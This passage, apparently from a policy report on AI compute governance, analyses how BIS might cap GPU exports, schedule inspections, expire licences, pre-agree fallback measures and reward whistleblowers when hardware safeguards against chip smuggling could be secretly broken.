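With 95% confidence in the safeguard, q is 5% and the cap is 200,000 GPUs. But the GPUs may stay in use for five years, and the decay model with a 15% yearly rate of breaks puts q at about 55% by the end of that period. The cap should be about 18,000, because BIS cannot recall the other 182,000 GPUs when its confidence falls. At $25,000 per GPU, the lower cap would cost chip companies about $4.5 billion in sales.

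Treaty members might prefer a cap that does not depend on an estimate of q. If 100,000 unmonitored GPUs would give a cheating country a decisive lead, the treaty could limit each country to 50,000 GPUs that rely on the same safeguard. Even if that safeguard failed completely, the country would still have too few unmonitored GPUs for a decisive lead. Safeguard designs with a common weakness would have to share one cap, because otherwise exploiting that weakness could free 50,000 GPUs per design.

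BIS also needs a limit on how many sites it leaves uninspected because their reports are clean. With the earlier figures, unannounced monthly visits to 5% of such sites would have only a 4.75% chance of catching any one cheating site. But if smugglers used the same break at ten sites, the chance that inspectors would catch at least one within three months is

1 − 0.9525³⁰ ≈ 0.77

or 77%, and one discovery would cast doubt on the clean reports from the other nine. BIS has to keep paying for the visits even when they find nothing.

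### Permissions that expire

A general permission to export could expire automatically unless BIS renewed it after a new test of whether the safeguard can be broken. An official who preferred not to test would then have to let the permission lapse or explain why it should continue.

The tests have to be frequent enough to leave time for a response. In the earlier treaty example, members had to detect cheating within 12 months. With yearly tests, they could miss this deadline if someone broke the safeguard just after a test. Tests every six months would leave a margin, but would require more laboratory work and create more uncertainty for buyers. For example, a bank might hesitate to finance a data centre whose permission to buy more GPUs could end in six months.

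Offline licensing could affect GPUs already abroad, unlike an expired export permission. Ansari describes a proposed scheme in which an expired licence would cut a GPU to 1% of its normal performance. Countries that import chips would probably object to giving chip-producing states, mainly the United States, that much power.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a compromise in which each country would issue its own licences from a small, known set of chips while its rival monitored those chips' communications. The rival could see licence renewals but not block them.

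### Fallback measures agreed in advance

If BIS decides how to respond only after discovering that a safeguard has been broken, exporters will have billions of dollars at stake and a strong reason to argue for delay. BIS could announce beforehand that, once it confirms a break, it will stop exports that rely on the affected safeguard and start inspecting the chips already abroad.

Many warnings will be ambiguous. *A system overview* points out that if states accept every anomaly as a malfunction, a cheat can safely offer that excuse, whereas treating every fault as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. Its author wants tests before deployment to learn what ordinary faults look like, and a procedure that ends by attributing each anomaly to error or malice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes responses that become gradually more severe:

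1. Ask the operator for an explanation.
2. Investigate the suspicious site or activity with more inspections or interviews.
3. Use more intrusive checks, which may expose some confidential information.
4. In extreme cases, demand that some or all of the operator's AI clusters shut down during the investigation.
5. Apply part of a penalty, so that a state cannot gain from a series of small, ambiguous violations.

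A shutdown would be expensive for an innocent operator. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, an operator with 100,000 idle GPUs would lose $4.8 million a day. The treaty could provide compensation for operators who are later cleared, but members would have to fund it in advance. They would also have to keep enough trained inspectors for the fallback plan, which would offset some of the safeguard's savings.

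### Rewards, protection and repairs

States and companies often have good reasons to stay silent about a broken safeguard, so a disclosure policy has to change their incentives. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces financial law, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information leads to, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. Prosecutors say Supermicro's associates diverted $510 million worth of servers in less than a month. If a court fined smugglers that amount, a similar scheme would pay an informant $51 million to $153 million.

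Such large rewards could attract false accusations, so the programme should pay only after independently confirming a report. The rewards could also tempt an insider to delay reporting while the smuggling, and therefore the fine, grew. A fixed payment for reporting a flaw before anyone exploits it would reduce this temptation.

Paying informants does little good if their government is watching them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests sending relevant staff on regular visits to a building secured by the inspectors. All visits would last the same amount of time, so that an employer could not tell who had reported something. Informants might also need asylum. A government could still send only loyal staff, but inspectors could look for omissions by comparing its list with the names on research papers.

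Companies need a different kind of protection, because even a generous bounty would be tiny compared with the sales a vendor would lose if reporting a flaw immediately ended its exports. BIS could stop relying on the reports affected by the flaw at once but let the vendor keep selling for a limited time to sites that inspectors visit. A vendor that had hidden the flaw would get no such period. Vendors would then lose fewer sales by reporting flaws, but BIS would need enough inspectors to make up for the lost reports.

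The vendor then has to repair the safeguard. If one key has leaked, the verifier can reject it and the vendor can replace that chip or its key. If a flaw could have exposed every key, rejecting them all would also cut off every honest owner. Replacing 4 million H100s would cost the $120 billion estimated earlier. *A system overview* proposes monitoring equipment that operators could add to existing data centres, with a target cost of less than 10% of the hardware's price, and ideally less than 1%. For those H100s, that would be under $12 billion, and ideally under $1.2 billion, but the system is still a draft design.

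### Does discounting remove the benefit?

A safeguard can reduce expected losses even if BIS keeps its inspectors, caps exports and distrusts the reports, though an exporter might object that it is pointless under those conditions. In the earlier break-even example, a safeguard with a 40% chance of being secretly broken still cut the expected loss from 40 to 22 when BIS relaxed nothing.

The objection is stronger if the safeguard's political support depends on larger exports or fewer inspections. BIS might then relax only some of its controls, starting with those whose removal would do least harm. Let f be the fraction it relaxes. Suppose the benefit is 10f and the extra loss after a secret break is 70f², so that each further relaxation does more harm than the one before. The expected loss is

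10 + 30q + 70qf² − 10f

which is lowest when f = 1 / (14q), or when f = 1 if the formula gives a larger number.

| Chance of a secret break (q) | Best share of controls to relax | Expected loss | Expected loss if BIS relaxes nothing | Expected loss if BIS relaxes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 5 | 11.5 | 5 |
| 10% | 71% | 9.4 | 13 | 10 |
| 20% | 36% | 14.2 | 16 | 20 |
| 40% | 18% | 21.1 | 22 | 40 |

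At a 20% chance of a break, BIS does best by relaxing about a third of its controls. At 40%, partial relaxation gains only 0.9 over relaxing nothing, so BIS might reasonably decide that the gain doesn't justify the extra administration.

Discounting would also give vendors a reason to make their chips more secure. Ansari warns that governance proposals that ignore attackers can create a false sense of security and delay better designs. If BIS gave every safeguard full credit, a vendor would gain no extra sales by improving security. Under the rule in the table, a vendor that convinced independent testers it had cut the chance of a secret break from 20% to 10% would roughly double the share of controls BIS could relax.
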